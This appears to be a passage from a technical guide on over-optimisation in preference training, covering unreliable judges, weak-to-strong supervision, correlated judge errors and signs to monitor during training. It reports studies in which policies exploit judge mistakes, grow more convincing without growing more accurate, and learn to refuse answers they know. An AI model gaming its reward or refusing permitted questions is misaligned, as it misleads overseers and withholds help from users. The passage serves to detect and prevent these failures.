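Over-optimisation usually begins with a judge that is right on ordinary responses and wrong on unusual ones. On some tasks, the judge can't rank even the ordinary responses. The passage questions in the study by Wen and colleagues came close to this. Raters chose between two answers, so guessing would have been wrong half the time. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, the raters were wrong 58.5% of the time. Training on labels that are wrong more often than right pushes a model in the opposite direction from the one the team intends.

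How well raters judge answers depends partly on their working conditions. The correct answers to the same questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. A team can therefore test its raters on a few hundred items with known answers, and give them more time or better tools if they do poorly. Others have proposed using language models to help raters by breaking a task into parts, writing test cases, or criticising or debating an answer. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on these methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

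If the judge is still close to chance after such help, the safest choice is to leave those prompts out of preference training. Alternatively, the team can build pairs in which the better response is known in advance, such as a checked proof and a copy with one damaged step. The policy may then learn to spot the inserted errors but not the ones it makes itself, so the inserted errors should resemble its real mistakes as closely as possible.

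### Can human-level comparisons train a stronger model?

This problem will grow if models write answers that no person can reliably rank. Delta learning suggests training on pairs of answers at or below human level, since people might still be able to tell which is better. A policy might learn from that difference to write better answers than any person could. If the set of pairs is fixed, no judge scores the policy's own answers during training, so the policy can't learn to exploit a judge's mistakes.

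The best evidence comes from Geng and colleagues, whose 8-billion-parameter policy improved when trained on preference pairs from weaker models. In a related experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on labels from much weaker ones. The strong models usually did better than their supervisors. But when the task was to predict human preferences between chatbot answers, which preference fine-tuning depends on, they typically recovered only about a tenth of the difference in performance between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels.

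The main objection is that people and models may share systematic errors, a possibility that the geometric argument for delta learning assumes away.

Adding judges doesn't solve this. If each judge's error has a shared part with variance $s^2$ and a private part with variance $v^2$, the variance of the average error over $k$ judges is $s^2 + v^2/k$. With both variances at 0.5, this is 1.0 for one judge, 0.6 for five and 0.505 for a hundred. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about optimisation, that training can still exploit an error after averaging if all the judges make it on the same responses.

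Yue and Vance found that when one of their four main judges rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three usually rejected it too (76% to 88% of the time). With a majority vote of five judges, the two models still refused to give 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they knew. The trained models were also more extreme than their judges. Llama refused to give between 62% and 95% of the capitals that its own judge would have accepted. Delta learning relies on the policy extending a difference beyond the training data, and here the difference it extended came from the judge's mistake.

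So the hope is reasonable for qualities that people compare correctly and would still compare correctly as answers improve, such as finding an error in a calculation. It is much weaker for qualities that people judge by appearance. In the study by Wen and colleagues, a policy trained on human judgements became more convincing without becoming more accurate. Experiments with small models can test both cases because a larger model or an answer key provides the ground truth, but there is no equivalent check for answers that no available judge can assess reliably.

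### Signs to monitor during training

The training reward can't reveal over-optimisation, because it keeps rising throughout. The DPO loss is no better, since Rafailov and colleagues found that both the loss and the policy's ranking accuracy had little relation to the quality of the policy's summaries. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends monitoring several other things, including the KL divergence, the likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses, and the responses with extreme rewards.

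KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, but no single value is safe for every method. PPO reaches a much higher KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. A team can find its own limit by saving checkpoints during a pilot run, having reliable raters compare them, and noting the KL divergence at which quality stopped improving. A policy with a small KL divergence can still be unsafe, because a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal.

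A held-out judge should score the same responses as the training judge without influencing the updates. If the training judge's score rises while the held-out score stays flat or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge. The held-out judge should come from different data and a different model family, since a similar judge would share too many of the training judge's errors. Comparing only average scores can miss the problem. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of the two rewards and found differences at high KL that the averages did not show.

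Human audits catch errors that all the automatic judges share, if the auditors have enough time. If 2% of responses have a serious fault, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Reading the highest-scoring responses is more efficient, since exploits are more common there. The auditors should not know which checkpoint produced each response. Some items should have known answers, so the team can check whether the auditors have begun to accept more wrong answers.

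Held-out scores and audits need to be split by prompt type and user type. Otherwise a policy can lose a whole category of answers, or mistreat 2% of its users, while every average looks normal. A simple check is to list the prompts that the starting model answered well and look for groups of them on which the trained model fails.

Response length is the easiest warning sign to check. If length rises steadily along with the reward, the team has reason to compare answers of similar length before continuing. Stable length doesn't rule out over-optimisation, since Rafailov and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in quality when they added a penalty for length. The team should also track the share of responses that contain apologies, refusals, agreement with the user, or any stock phrase that has recently become common.

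When several of these signs worsen together, evidence from repeated rounds of training suggests correcting the judge and then restarting from the SFT model or an early checkpoint. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, policies that had already over-optimised seldom recovered, even when they continued training against a better reward model.
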